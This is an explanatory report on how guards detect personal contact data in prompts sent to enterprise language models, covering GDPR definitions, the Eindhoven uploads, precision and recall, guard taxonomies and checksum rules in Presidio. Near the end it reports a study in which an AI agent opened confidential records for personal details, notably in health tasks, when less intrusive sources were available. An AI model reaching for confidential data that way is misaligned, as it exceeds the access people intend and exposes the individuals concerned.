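# Detecting Personal Contact Data in Prompts Sent to Enterprise Language Models

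## Personal contact data in workplace prompts

Companies often use a guard, a separate automatic check that inspects a prompt before a large language model (a program that writes text in reply to text) receives it. The prompt includes the user's request and anything pasted with it, such as an email thread, a spreadsheet or a customer's whole file. The guard looks for personal details such as phone numbers, email addresses and bank account numbers. When it finds one, it may block the prompt, replace the detail with a placeholder, or let the prompt through and alert someone. Some guards search for fixed patterns of characters, some mark the exact stretches of text that are personal (span detectors), and some classify the prompt as a whole (whole-prompt guards). Guards can run on the employee's computer, on the company's network or beside the model.

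The worry is mostly about people doing their jobs. An employee wants a letter written or a file summarised, and the quickest way is to paste in what is already on the screen. Take a clerk in a supplier's accounts department who is chasing a late payment and types this:

> Write a reminder to Priya Shah (priya.shah@example.com, 020 7946 0123) that order 2079460188 is unpaid. She can pay into GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32.

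The string beginning GB82 is an IBAN, the international format for bank account numbers, and identifies the supplier's own account. The ten-digit order number could be mistaken for a London phone number written without the leading zero. The prompt doesn't show whether Priya Shah is a private customer or handles invoices for a company.

### Where the text goes

The clerk's computer sends the whole prompt to the servers of the company that runs the model, which is OpenAI in the case of ChatGPT. The model processes all of it before producing the first word of the reminder, and by then the provider has Shah's email address and phone number. A filter on the answer could keep both out of the finished letter, but it would not remove the provider's copy. The clerk already had these details, so the provider is the new recipient. The model did not need them to write a polite reminder to a named customer.

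The kind of account largely determines how long the provider keeps the text and what it may do with it. Illingworth's *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?* compiles the providers' published terms as of December 2026.

| Service | Personal account | Business account |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | OpenAI may train its models on the content unless the user switches this off | No training by default, unless the organisation has signed a separate agreement |
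| Claude (Anthropic) | With the training setting on, Anthropic trains on chats and can keep data for up to five years; with it off, 30 days | No training by default |
| Gemini (Google) | Human reviewers read a subset of chats, and Google keeps those for up to three years; with the history setting off, Google still keeps chats for around two months | No human review, and no training of models outside the organisation, without permission |

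Training on prompts is a risk because language models memorise some of their training text and can later leak it. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), a study of what people disclose to chatbots, notes that a provider could also use conversations to target advertising, sell them to data brokers or lose them to hackers.

A business account removes some of these risks, but somebody still keeps the text. Microsoft's Copilot stores both the prompt and the answer, as Illingworth notes, and the employer's administrators can search them and decide how long to keep them. When Dutch officials use ChatGPT or Copilot to prepare policy, their chats may become public under the country's open-government act, as Hartholt reported in *Ook ChatGPT-gesprekken van ambtenaren kunnen openbaar worden via Woo* (2026). Deleting the chats can also have legal consequences.

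### Personal data and contact data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, covers a broad category of personal data. The European Commission's *Data protection explained* defines personal data as "any information that relates to an identified or identifiable living individual". This includes separate pieces of information that together identify a particular person. It also includes encrypted or pseudonymised data (with a code in place of the name, for instance) if someone can use them to re-identify the person. Technical sources more often use the term personally identifiable information (PII), usually for a narrower list of identifiers such as names, phone numbers and passport numbers.

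Contact data are the details people use to reach or pay someone: a phone number, email address, postal address, or bank account number. Business contact data are contact details that belong to a person's job or to a company, such as a work email address or a supplier's account number.

Business contact data can be personal data. The European Commission's examples of personal data include an email address of the form name.surname@company.com, along with a home address and an identification card number. Its examples of data that are not personal include info@company.com and a company registration number. The difference between the two email addresses is that the named one leads to one person and the generic one normally does not.

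Whether a work email address is personal data can depend on the size of the company. LegalVision, a law firm, gives the example of jsales@company.com, which combines an initial with a department name. In a large company the address may not identify anyone in particular, but it may still be personal data if the company is small enough for everyone to know who "j" in sales is. A guard that checks only the characters of the address cannot determine the company's size.

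The clerk's prompt contains most of these cases. Shah's name is personal data, and so is her email address, whether she uses it at home or at work. The phone number might be a switchboard if it stood alone, but the prompt ties it to her. The order number is harder. If she is a private customer, the fact that she has not paid for order 2079460188 is information about her, even though no list of identifiers would include it. The supplier's account number says nothing about her at all. It belongs to a company, much like a registration number, and the supplier wants its customers to have it. (If the supplier were one self-employed person, the account would relate to a living individual after all.)

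None of this makes the prompt unlawful. The GDPR sets conditions for handling personal data, and companies routinely handle customers' names and addresses. Whether the clerk may send these details to a language model depends on factors outside the text, such as the employer's policy and its contract with the provider. The same prompt may be acceptable in a company's own Copilot account but a reportable breach in a private ChatGPT account.

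### The Eindhoven uploads

In autumn 2025, employees of the Dutch municipality of Eindhoven put personal data about residents and colleagues into ChatGPT and other public AI websites. Most of the data came from departments that provide care and support to residents. The files included documents under the Dutch Youth Act, internal reports and CVs. According to Illingworth's summary of December 2025 coverage by the regional broadcaster Omroep Brabant, the municipality discovered the uploads by checking a sample of its outgoing data traffic. On 23 October 2025, it notified the Dutch privacy regulator and barred its staff from using public AI sites. The trade site Techzine also covered the block.

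The municipality said it could not establish how much its staff had uploaded. In June 2026, again according to Illingworth, the national broadcaster NOS reported that staff had uploaded more than 1,000 documents in a single month. The municipality had asked OpenAI to delete the files, but OpenAI had not confirmed that they were gone.

Gemeente Eindhoven (2025) published a privacy policy in the municipal gazette on 26 September, less than four weeks before the report to the regulator. The policy defines personal data in the GDPR's terms, as all information about an identified or identifiable person, and counts agency workers and interns among the municipality's employees. The uploads still happened, and *AI in the Workplace* (Westhoeve, 2026), a note for the Dutch law firm Ploum, attributes them to ignorance and convenience, not malice. That explanation is plausible, and it is also the usual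 argument for a guard, because a person in a hurry does not stop to consult a policy. The sample check did detect personal data, but only after the text had been uploaded.

The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), had already warned employers about workplace chatbots. According to an English summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the AP had seen an increase in reports of data breaches caused by chatbots at work. Security Management reported that the AP defines a data breach as access to personal data that nobody permitted or intended, and that typing personal data into a chatbot can give the chatbot's provider such access. If an employee uses a chatbot against the employer's rules and enters personal data, that is a breach, even if no one steals or publishes the data. Computable describes a case similar to the clerk's, in which an employee of a telecom company entered a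 file with customers' addresses, among other things, into an AI chatbot.

### How often it happens

Nobody has a good figure for this, and the published counts measure rather different things.

The largest recent count comes from Zscaler, a security company that inspects its customers' internet traffic. Palmer (2026), in *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year*, reports that Zscaler counted over 410 million violations of data-loss-prevention policies related to ChatGPT, 99% more than a year earlier. Data-loss-prevention software compares outgoing text with a company's rules about what may leave, so a violation means that some traffic matched a rule. The rules covered source code, financial records and health data as well as PII, and the total does not show how many matches involved phone numbers or email addresses, or how many were correct.

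Zscaler drew its data from 989.3 billion AI-related transactions in its own cloud between January and December 2025. The 410 million ChatGPT violations equal about 0.04% of that total, but the total covers every AI tool, so the share for ChatGPT itself must be higher. The volume of data going into AI tools also grew by 93%, to 18,033 terabytes, so the near-doubling of violations is about what one would expect if employees were no more careless than before. Zscaler also sells the kind of traffic inspection that its report recommends, which is a reason for some caution about the headline number. The report's data on how information leaves is more useful. The writing assistant Grammarly accounted for 38% of the transfers and ChatGPT for 21%, which Zscaler attributes to people using such tools without thinking.

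Official breach statistics have the opposite weakness, since they include only what organisations notice and report. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Datalekkenrapportage 2025* records 39,407 reported breaches in the Netherlands in 2025, up from 37,839 in 2024. Cyberattacks caused 2,428 of them, about 6%. The total covers breaches of every kind, and an episode like Eindhoven's, which involved a thousand documents or more, presumably counts as a single report.

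Academic researchers have studied prompts directly, though the best-known study is now old and did not sample workplaces. Mireshghallah and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from people who got free access in return for sharing their chats. They drew 5,000 English conversations, at most one per IP address, and ran a commercial PII detector from Microsoft on them. The detector flagged PII in over 70% of the queries.

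That figure needs to be broken down by type of data before anyone applies it to an office. Most detections were names of people and organisations, and many of the names came from stories and role-play, where the person may not exist. Email and postal addresses were among the rarest types, but when the researchers checked these by hand, almost all were correctly labelled and many belonged to real people. None of the strings that the detector labelled as IBANs were bank account numbers, and most were access tokens for online services. WildChat's curators had also already removed some PII from the data with a rule-based tool, although in the researchers' experience it often missed badly formatted details.

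The link between the task and the presence of PII carries over best to the workplace. The detector found PII in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests, where the user has no particular wish to discuss anyone. People who wanted help with a message often pasted private texts and emails word for word, especially about work and money. The clerk's reminder is a request of this type.

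### Scoring a guard

A count of alarms means little unless we also know how many alarms were correct and how many cases the guard missed. Suppose a company's employees send 1,000 prompts in a day, and 50 contain personal contact data that the company wants to catch. The counts below are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt contains such data (50) | 40 | 10 |
| Harmless prompt (950) | 20 | 930 |

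Recall is the share of real cases the guard catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, here 40 of 60, or 67%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts it flags, here 20 of 950, or about 2%.

People easily confuse the false-positive rate with the share of alarms that are wrong. In this example the guard flags only 2% of harmless prompts, yet a third of its alarms are false. The gap widens as real cases become rarer. If only 5 of the 1,000 prompts contained personal contact data, a guard with the same recall and false-positive rate would catch 4 of them and raise about 21 false alarms, so its precision would fall to 16%. A customer who knows only that a vendor's false-positive rate is low therefore knows little about how many alarms will be worth reading.

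F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The counts in the table give an F1 of 0.73. The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two, so a guard cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything (perfect recall, poor precision) or by flagging only the most obvious case.

Many guards first compute a score for how likely it is that a prompt, or a stretch of text in it, is personal data. The threshold is the score above which the guard raises an alarm. Suppose the company raises the threshold, and the guard now gives 30 alarms, 28 of them right. Precision rises to 93% and the false-positive rate drops to 0.2%, but recall falls to 56%. F1 hardly changes, from 0.73 to 0.70, even though the number of prompts with personal data that the guard misses rises from 10 to 22. A company worried about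 another incident like the one in Eindhoven would want a lower threshold than a company whose staff complain about blocked prompts, and F1 would not help either of them choose.

All these figures also depend on the unit of counting. Suppose a guard should find three items in the clerk's prompt, Shah's name, email address and phone number, but marks only the email address correctly and mistakes the order number for a phone number. Counted by prompts, this is a success, because the guard raised an alarm on a prompt that contained personal data. Counted by items, recall is one in three and precision is one in two. If the guard also marks the supplier's IBAN, whether that is a correct detection or a false alarm depends on the guard's list of categories.

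## What the category lists count as a privacy violation

Whether a guard should flag the supplier's account number depends on its taxonomy, the list of categories it can assign, with their definitions. Published taxonomies differ a good deal, but there are two main kinds. Builders of chatbot safety filters list a dozen or so harms, such as violence, fraud and the exposure of private information. Builders of redaction tools list types of data, such as phone numbers and passport numbers, regardless of the writer's intent. Because both groups use the words "privacy" and "PII", a company can easily buy the wrong kind of list.

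### Lists of harms

Meta's Llama Guard is a family of language models that classify prompts and answers by hazard. According to the Llama Guard 4 model card, as hosted by NVIDIA, its privacy category, S7, covers responses with "sensitive, nonpublic personal information that could undermine someone's physical, digital, or financial security". Personal information therefore counts only if it is sensitive, nonpublic and potentially harmful.

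Meta wrote S7 about responses, although its *Model Cards & Prompt formats* presents Llama Guard 4 as a check on prompts too. Presumably, S7 applies to a prompt when the user is trying to get such a response. The category follows a hazard taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium whose AILuminate benchmark also judges responses. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, testers send hazardous prompts to an AI system, record its responses and use evaluator models to decide which responses break the rules.

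Llama Guard 2 had a simpler test that depended partly on who the person was: Meta wanted AI models not to create content with "sensitive, personal information about private individuals". Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* catalogue page shows that, by Llama Guard 3, Meta had replaced this with the present wording about what someone could do with the information.

*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) defines privacy violations much more broadly. It presents a dataset of 34,248 prompts and conversations, made at NVIDIA for training guard models. The dataset's PII/Privacy category prohibits text that requests PII or mentions details such as a name, address, phone number or social media handle. It also prohibits text that contains non-public PII that could reveal who the user is, such as a date of birth, national ID or financial data, and text that breaks privacy laws such as the GDPR.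 The category permits explanations of what PII means and what privacy laws require.

Taken literally, the first prohibition makes "Who was Ada Lovelace?" a violation, because the question mentions a name. The annotators can hardly have applied it that way. Ghosh and colleagues told them to judge tone and context rather than individual words, and to mark text that is not toxic as Safe. An annotator could therefore label the clerk's reminder a privacy violation by following the category definition, or Safe by following the general instructions. Annotators could also choose Needs Caution for unclear cases, and they did so for about 13% of the examples they labelled. The researchers counted these as safe when training their own guards.

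The guard may not receive the full definition. The version that Ghosh and colleagues chose as their best received only the category names, and adding the definitions did not consistently improve the results. They suspect that the underlying language model had already learned roughly what the names meant. A company that reads the definition of PII/Privacy therefore learns less than it might expect about what the guard will flag.

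The third harm-based list is in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen Team, which defines its Personally Identifiable Information category as content offering "unauthorized sharing or disclosure of sensitive personal identifying information". Its examples include names, phone numbers, medical records and financial details. A prompt rarely shows whether its writer had permission, so a guard is least able to check the "unauthorized" part of the definition.

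Qwen3Guard labels content as Safe, Unsafe or Controversial, where Controversial means that its harmfulness depends on context. The Qwen Team produced the Controversial labels by training stricter and more lenient models and selecting the texts that they classified differently. This is a reasonable way to find borderline texts, but it does not establish whether anyone authorised a disclosure in a case like the clerk's.

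A list of harms can also be very detailed. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) uses a taxonomy of 996 labels, and its branch for personal information, privacy and intellectual property has 129 labels at the most specific level. The branch covers surveillance and the misuse of drones as well as the exposure of PII. To make training data, Stepanov and Smechov had a language model write 30 unsafe prompts for each category in the taxonomy, so most of the added detail describes kinds of misuse. They also included categories for harmless text on sensitive subjects, to keep the guard from flagging it.

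### Lists of data types

In *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) define eight types of private information for the filter, a small span detector. To test it, they had to convert the finer labels of PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic dataset that AI4Privacy publishes for training redaction tools, to these eight types. The table lists both sets.

| Privacy Filter label | What it covers | AI4Privacy labels converted to it |
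|---|---|---|
| `account_number` | "A credit card number, bank account number, or other account identifier" | iban, banknum, bic, account, creditcard, cryptoaddress, taxnum, socialnumber, passport, idcard, driverlicense, docnum |
| `private_email` | An email address that someone uses privately, or that points to a private person | email |
| `private_phone` | "A phone number associated with a private person" | tel |
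| `private_address` | "A specific location or address associated with a private person" | street, building, secaddress, postcode, city, geocoord, bankstreet, bankpostcode, bankmunicip |
| `private_person` | A private person's name, or a username or handle that identifies someone | two labels for given names, three for last names, title, username |
| `private_date` | A date of birth, or another date that identifies a private person | dob, date, cardexpiry |
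| `private_url` | A web or IP address that identifies a private person or is meant for a private audience | ip |
| `secret` | A password, API key (a code that gives software access to a service) or other credential | pass, pin, otp |

Cloudflare, which runs network services for other companies' websites, uses shorter definitions. Its *PII detection* lists 13 types of data that the service can find in prompts on their way to a customer's language-model application. They include `PERSON`, `EMAIL_ADDRESS`, `PHONE_NUMBER`, `LOCATION` and `BANK_ACCOUNT`, along with dates, web addresses and several official identity numbers. The description of `BANK_ACCOUNT` is just "Bank account number". Nothing in the list refers to harm, permission or who owns the data.

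### Asking for data and supplying it

"Find out where Priya Shah lives" contains only one piece of personal data, her name, but harm-based lists are meant to catch requests like this. A helpful answer would contain her home address, which could fall under Llama Guard's S7. Qwen3Guard is intended to flag prompts that try to elicit unsafe answers, and Aegis 2.0 prohibits requests for PII. Privacy Filter and Cloudflare's detector would mark only the name, and Cloudflare's detector would flag nothing if the company had chosen to ignore names.

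The clerk's prompt contains personal data but doesn't request any. The right answer is a polite letter to someone whose details the clerk already has, so a guard that checks for dangerous answers is unlikely to flag the prompt.

The Aegis 2.0 definition of PII/Privacy covers both asking for personal information and supplying it. The label therefore doesn't distinguish an employee looking for someone's address from one who pasted in too much of an email, although a security team would respond to those very differently. Annotators also judged whole conversations, and when a conversation was unsafe, Ghosh and colleagues labelled its prompt unsafe too, reasoning that the prompt was either unsafe itself or had drawn out an unsafe answer. Some prompts may therefore carry the PII/Privacy label because of what the model wrote next.

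Cory and Küpper (2026), in *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity*, study what web and mobile apps send over the internet. Their system, by contrast, assigns a label only when an actual value is present, so an empty form field named "email" does not count. That rule suits accidental disclosure, where the question is whether data was sent, but it does not cover requests for data.

### Private people and business contacts

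Cloudflare's types and the AI4Privacy labels for phone numbers and email addresses cover any number or address, including those that don't belong to an individual. A large company's switchboard number counts as a `PHONE_NUMBER`, and info@company.com counts as an `EMAIL_ADDRESS`. A business that blocks either type will therefore stop a good deal of ordinary correspondence.

OpenAI's definitions look better suited to an office, since they limit phone numbers and addresses to those of a private person. But "private person" can mean someone who is not a public figure, or someone acting outside their job. Priya Shah, who handles invoices for a customer, is private only in the first sense. De Bourcy and colleagues mention an internal version of the filter that separates private from public information, and their example of a public address is an official state residence. That suggests the first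 meaning, under which Shah's work phone number is private. The email definition leads to the same result more directly, because it covers any address that identifies a private person, and priya.shah@example.com identifies her no matter who pays for the account.

The label conversion for PII-Masking-300k turns every AI4Privacy `email` into a `private_email` and every `tel` into a `private_phone`, so the filter's score on this dataset doesn't show whether it can tell a business contact from a private one. The conversion also turns `bankstreet` and `bankpostcode` into `private_address`, though judging by their names, these labels are for a bank's address.

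Among the harm-based lists, Llama Guard's "nonpublic" excludes much of what a company publishes on its website, and its "sensitive" probably excludes most work phone numbers. Aegis 2.0 also has a condition about public availability, but only in its second prohibition. Its first prohibition covers names and phone numbers and makes no exception for public or business details.

### Personal and company accounts

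All three data-type lists have a label that covers the supplier's IBAN: `account_number` in Privacy Filter, `iban` in AI4Privacy and `BANK_ACCOUNT` in Cloudflare's list. None of them separates a person's account from a company's. Privacy Filter limits names, phone numbers and addresses to private people, but its definition of `account_number` has no such condition. De Bourcy and colleagues write that the labels as a whole should cover attributes that identify real people, which would exclude the supplier's account, but someone who followed the label's own definition would mark it.

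The harm-based lists mention money only in passing. S7 refers to financial security, Aegis 2.0 gives financial data as an example of non-public PII, and Qwen3Guard includes "financial details". All three categories concern personal information, so in principle they exclude a company's account, but they could include a customer's or an employee's.

Privacy laws do not agree about bank details either. Many classify some personal data as sensitive and set stricter conditions for its use. *PRIVACYSKILLS* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026), a study of where AI agents look up personal information, compared which data four laws treat as sensitive.

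| Law | Does it list financial accounts as sensitive? |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 9 (European Union) | No |
| LGPD, Article 5(II) (Brazil) | No |
| CCPA, section 1798.140(ae) (California) | Yes, when the account details come with credentials that give access |
| PIPL, Article 28 (China) | Yes |

The lists differ because they serve different purposes. The European and Brazilian lists consist mostly of traits for which people suffer discrimination, such as health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions and sex life. A bank account number reveals none of these. China's law covers data whose leak could harm a person's property, dignity or safety, which clearly includes financial accounts. California's condition about credentials also suggests a concern with theft, since an account number usually can't open the account without its password.

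Data missing from a list can still be protected. Under the GDPR, a customer's bank account number is still personal data, so the ordinary rules apply to it. The supplier's IBAN would not meet California's condition even if it belonged to a person, because the clerk did not type a password with it.

### One broad label or many fine ones

Privacy Filter gives the same label, `account_number`, to an IBAN, a passport number and a BIC, the code that identifies a bank. A company may want to let employees send supplier account numbers to a language model but never passport numbers. It can't write that rule using `account_number`, but it easily can using the AI4Privacy or Cloudflare types. Aegis 2.0 is even coarser than Privacy Filter, with one label for everything from a first name to a medical record.

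Cloudflare's service has a field that is true whenever it detects any PII, including the names, dates and places common in normal conversation. Cloudflare warns that blocking on this field produces many false alarms and recommends rules for specific types of PII instead. A customer-support chatbot, for instance, might block card numbers and US social security numbers but ignore names.

More labels don't help if they make the wrong distinctions. The table above lists 37 AI4Privacy labels, including five for parts of a person's name but none for a business contact or a company account. Detailed labels usually distinguish data by format, because a labeller can see the format but often can't tell from the text who owns the data or what it is for.

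A detector trained on one category list can also perform poorly on another. Cory and Küpper point out that PII taxonomies vary in scope and detail and are rarely fully compatible, and that a trained detector is tied to the labels it learned. De Bourcy and colleagues found this with Privacy Filter on SPY, a synthetic dataset of legal questions and medical consultations. SPY counts only information about the person asking as PII, while Privacy Filter also marks information about other people. The filter's precision on SPY was 41%. After training on a tenth of the SPY training data, its F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.96. Some of the original gap came from unusual account numbers, which lowered recall, but much of the low precision came from the difference in definitions.

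This matters to a company because users cannot edit Privacy Filter's definitions while it is running and have to train it further on examples of their own policy to change them. Cory and Küpper instead give a general language model the taxonomy along with each message. They found this works well for concrete types of data, which suggests that a company could change its list without retraining.

### The clerk's prompt under each list

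The table applies the wording of each definition to the clerk's prompt. A trained guard may behave differently. The first row gives the GDPR's position for comparison.

| List | Shah's name, email and phone | Unpaid order 2079460188 | Supplier's IBAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR definition | Personal data | Personal data if Shah is a private customer | Not personal data |
| Llama Guard, S7 | Probably no violation | Probably no violation | No violation |
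| Aegis 2.0, PII/Privacy | Violation | Probably no violation | Probably no violation |
| Qwen3Guard, PII | Violation only if unauthorised | Violation only if unauthorised and about Shah herself | No violation |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Marked, if Shah counts as a private person | Not marked | Marked as `account_number` |
| AI4Privacy | Marked as name parts, `email` and `tel` | No clear label | Marked as `iban` |
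| Cloudflare | Marked as `PERSON`, `EMAIL_ADDRESS` and `PHONE_NUMBER` | Not marked | Marked as `BANK_ACCOUNT` |

The harm-based lists disagree about Shah's contact details because each sets a different condition. Her phone number may well be nonpublic, but a payment reminder seems unlikely to undermine her security, so S7 probably does not apply. Aegis 2.0 requires only that the prompt mention the details. Whether Qwen3Guard's category applies depends on the employer's policy and its contract with the provider, and neither is in the prompt. For the data-type lists, the only doubt is whether Shah meets OpenAI's definition of a private person.

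If Shah is a private customer, the order reveals a debt, which some people would mind more than the disclosure of an email address. Aegis 2.0 mentions only financial data that could identify the user, who here is the clerk. An unpaid bill might count as one of Qwen3Guard's "financial details". The data-type lists have no category for a debt. At most, someone might stretch AI4Privacy's `docnum`, presumably meant for document numbers, to cover the order number.

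All three data-type lists therefore mark the IBAN, which is not Shah's data, and leave the debt unmarked. The harm-based lists do better on the IBAN because they cover only personal information. But S7 probably doesn't cover anything else in the prompt either.

### What a company gives up with a list of harms

IBM's *personal information in prompt*, an entry in the company's catalogue of AI risks, treats a prompt like the clerk's as a risk in itself because whoever runs the model may store or reuse it. A harm-based list normally has no category for such prompts. A company that relies on one to stop accidental disclosure is screening for people who want to misuse personal data, although most of its employees only want help with ordinary tasks such as writing a letter.

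Some of these definitions could miss uploads like those in Eindhoven, where staff gave files about children in care to a public website. The files are clearly sensitive and nonpublic, but a request to summarise one is innocent, and someone applying S7 would still have to decide whether the file could undermine a child's physical, digital or financial security. Qwen3Guard's definition fits better, since the staff presumably had no authority to share the files with the site, but a guard would need that information to apply the definition. Aegis 2.0 easily covers the files, but it also covers every prompt that contains a name.

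A whole-prompt guard that uses one of these lists returns a verdict and perhaps a category, but does not mark the words responsible. The company can therefore block the clerk's prompt or let it through, but it cannot replace the phone number with a placeholder and send the rest. It also cannot treat an email address differently from a bank account number, because both fall in the same category.

A list of harms works well for catching requests for private information. If someone asks a customer-service chatbot for another customer's home address, a list of data types may find only a name in the request, but S7 is meant to cover the answer the person wants. A list of harms can also cover private information that has no fixed format, such as an account of someone's illness. Because S7 requires information to be sensitive and nonpublic, it should in principle not flag most business correspondence.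 A company that offers a chatbot to the public has good reason to use such a list, but it would still need a list of data types to find personal data that its own staff paste into prompts.

### How far people and models agree

All these definitions rest on the assumption that people broadly agree on what is private. Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation* using 250 texts, including blog posts, medical questions, product reviews and emails from the energy company Enron. They asked 677 people from 45 countries to rate texts from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private), and each text received about 55 ratings. Thirteen language models rated all 250 on the same scale.

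Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Among the people it was 0.39, which is low. Among the models it averaged 0.58 but varied widely, from 0.84 among the proprietary models to only 0.13 between the two smallest open models. The low agreement between the small models matters for a company that wants to run one on its own computers to keep prompts in-house.

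Most of the larger models came close to the average human rating of a text but matched individual people's ratings much less closely. Their ratings were also more cautious, with more 3s and 4s and fewer 1s and 2s than people gave. A model asked simply to flag private text would therefore probably flag more than the average employee thinks necessary, and some employees would think it flagged far too much or far too little.

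The study examined how private a text was, which is not quite the same as whether an employee may send it to a provider. A text can be sensitive without containing identifying details. In one of the study's texts, the writer describes living with obsessive-compulsive disorder and feeling like a burden on a spouse, but gives no name, number or address. Cloudflare's list covers expressions of time such as "last night", but none of the data-type lists above has a type for the illness or the guilt.

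Models' choices do not follow the legal lists either. Biéchy and colleagues gave AI agents tasks that needed one personal detail and let them ask the user, look in a public source or open a confidential record. With no guidance about privacy, Mistral Small 3.2, a French model, opened the confidential record in about 52% of the tasks about health, which Article 9 of the GDPR lists as sensitive. It did so in only about 8% of the tasks about location and private communications, which Article 9 does not list. The test measured where agents look, not what they would flag, but it gives reason to doubt that a model left to its own judgement will apply the law.

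People who label training data answer a narrower question, and they agree more often. Ghosh and colleagues report about 74% agreement between the annotators of Aegis 2.0, but the figure covers all categories, and PII/Privacy was one of the rarer ones. De Bourcy and colleagues had a reasoning model review the disputed labels in PII-Masking-300k. Where Privacy Filter had marked something that the dataset had not, human reviewers checked 100 of the model's decisions and agreed with all of them. Where the dataset had a label and the filter had marked nothing, they agreed only 85% of the time, and the researchers left those labels unchanged. The reviewers who checked the 100 decisions only had to accept or reject them, which probably made agreement easier than labelling the text from scratch.

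## Patterns, checksums and nearby words

Many of the identifiers on a data-type list have a fixed format. Banks write IBANs in an agreed format, and every email address contains an @ sign. A guard can find such identifiers with rules alone. It first searches for candidates with a regular expression, a formal description of a string of characters. It then runs a validity test to reject candidates that cannot be real. Certain words nearby may raise a candidate's score, and the guard reports the candidate if the score reaches a threshold.

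Presidio, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for finding and masking PII, works this way. The table shows how it treats four types of data, according to the code in the *Presidio Analyzer API Reference*.

| Type | What the rule looks for | Starting score | Validity test | Score after passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card number | 13 to 17 digits with a plausible beginning | 0.3 | Luhn checksum | 1.0 |
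| IBAN | Two capital letters, two digits, then groups of letters and digits | 0.5 | IBAN checksum and the country's format | 1.0 |
| Email address | Permitted characters, an @ sign and a domain with a dot | 0.5 | The domain has a recognised ending, such as .com | 1.0 |
| Phone number | A number that is valid in one of the listed countries | 0.4 | No further test | 0.4 |

If a candidate fails its test, Presidio discards it. The starting scores are fixed numbers in the code, not measured probabilities, so a score of 0.4 does not mean that 40% of such candidates are phone numbers.

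Presidio's card pattern excludes 13-digit numbers that begin with 1, presumably because computers often record the current time in that form. It also excludes every number that begins with 2, so it misses some Mastercard numbers. US social security numbers have no check digit, so Presidio rejects impossible ones, such as nine identical digits, and well-known samples such as 123456789.

Email addresses are the easiest contact data to find, because the format is the same in every country and little else looks like it. Shah's address scores 1.0, but so would a generic address like info@company.com.

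### The IBAN test

The two digits after the country code in an IBAN, 82 in the clerk's prompt, are check digits that depend on the rest of the number. The code of validators, a Python library, tests them in three steps, shown here for GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32:

1. Move the first four characters to the end: WEST12345698765432GB82.
2. Turn each letter into a number, with A as 10, B as 11 and so on up to Z as 35. W becomes 32, E 14, S 28, T 29, G 16 and B 11, which gives 3214282912345698765432161182.
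3. Divide by 97. The IBAN passes if the remainder is 1.

The number is too long for most pocket calculators, but you can divide it by 97 one piece at a time, putting each remainder in front of the next piece. 321428291 leaves 70, 702345698 leaves 29, 297654321 leaves 24, and 2461182 leaves 1, so the supplier's IBAN passes.

The IBAN checksum test divides by 97 and accepts only one of the 97 possible remainders, so about 1 in 97 random strings passes. Most of the access tokens that a detector mislabeled as IBANs in the WildChat conversations would therefore fail. Presidio also checks the relevant country's IBAN format, which excludes more of them.

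Banks use the check digits to catch typing errors. Rosetta Code's *IBAN*, a collection of programs for this test, applies it to GB82 TEST 1234 5698 7654 32 and to a version with 1243 in place of 1234, and both fail. A guard that ignores strings that fail the test will therefore miss a real IBAN with one mistyped digit, even though the other 21 characters may be enough to identify the account.

### The Luhn test

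The last digit of a payment card number is a check digit. Presidio's demo text on Hugging Face includes the card number 4095-2609-9393-4932. The test for such a number doubles every second digit, counting from the right, and adds together the digits of any two-digit result, so 9 becomes 18 and then 9 again. The number passes if the sum of all the resulting digits, including those that weren't doubled, is a multiple of 10.

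| | First group | Second group | Third group | Fourth group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card number | 4095 | 2609 | 9393 | 4932 |
| After doubling | 8095 | 4609 | 9393 | 8962 |
| Sum of the digits | 22 | 19 | 24 | 25 |

The total is 90, so the number passes. For any first 15 digits, exactly one last digit works, which means 1 in 10 random numbers passes.

The checksum is a weak test for a company whose own reference numbers resemble card numbers. If a delivery firm used random 16-digit tracking numbers beginning with 6, Presidio would give about 100 of every 1,000 the maximum score, and raising the threshold would not remove these false matches.

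### Phone numbers

Phone numbers have no check digit, so a guard can check only whether a number has a length and prefix that some country uses. Micro Focus' *telephone grammar*, part of the documentation for a commercial detection product, marks phone numbers as having no checksum and provides separate rules for numbers with and without a label such as "Tel:".

A program that detects phone numbers has to know which country's rules apply. Presidio leaves the matching to a Python version of libphonenumber, which, according to its documentation, must assume a country unless the number begins with a plus sign. People also write the same number in several ways. SAS's *Phone Match Definition* lists four versions of one Brazilian number, from (66) 4134 3945 to 0041 55 (66) 4134 3945, with different prefixes for dialling from elsewhere.

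By default, Presidio tries eight country codes: US, UK, DE, FE, IL, IN, CA and BR. UK and FE look like mistakes, because the libphonenumber example uses GB for a British number and no country has the code FE. Shah's London number may still match by chance, because 020 is also the area code of Pune in India. The Netherlands is not on the list, so a municipality like Eindhoven would have to add it to find Dutch numbers in their usual local form.

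The clerk's order number, 2079460188, has ten digits and begins with 207, the area code for Maine. It is a plausible phone number under US numbering rules, and Presidio should give it the same 0.4 confidence score as a real one.

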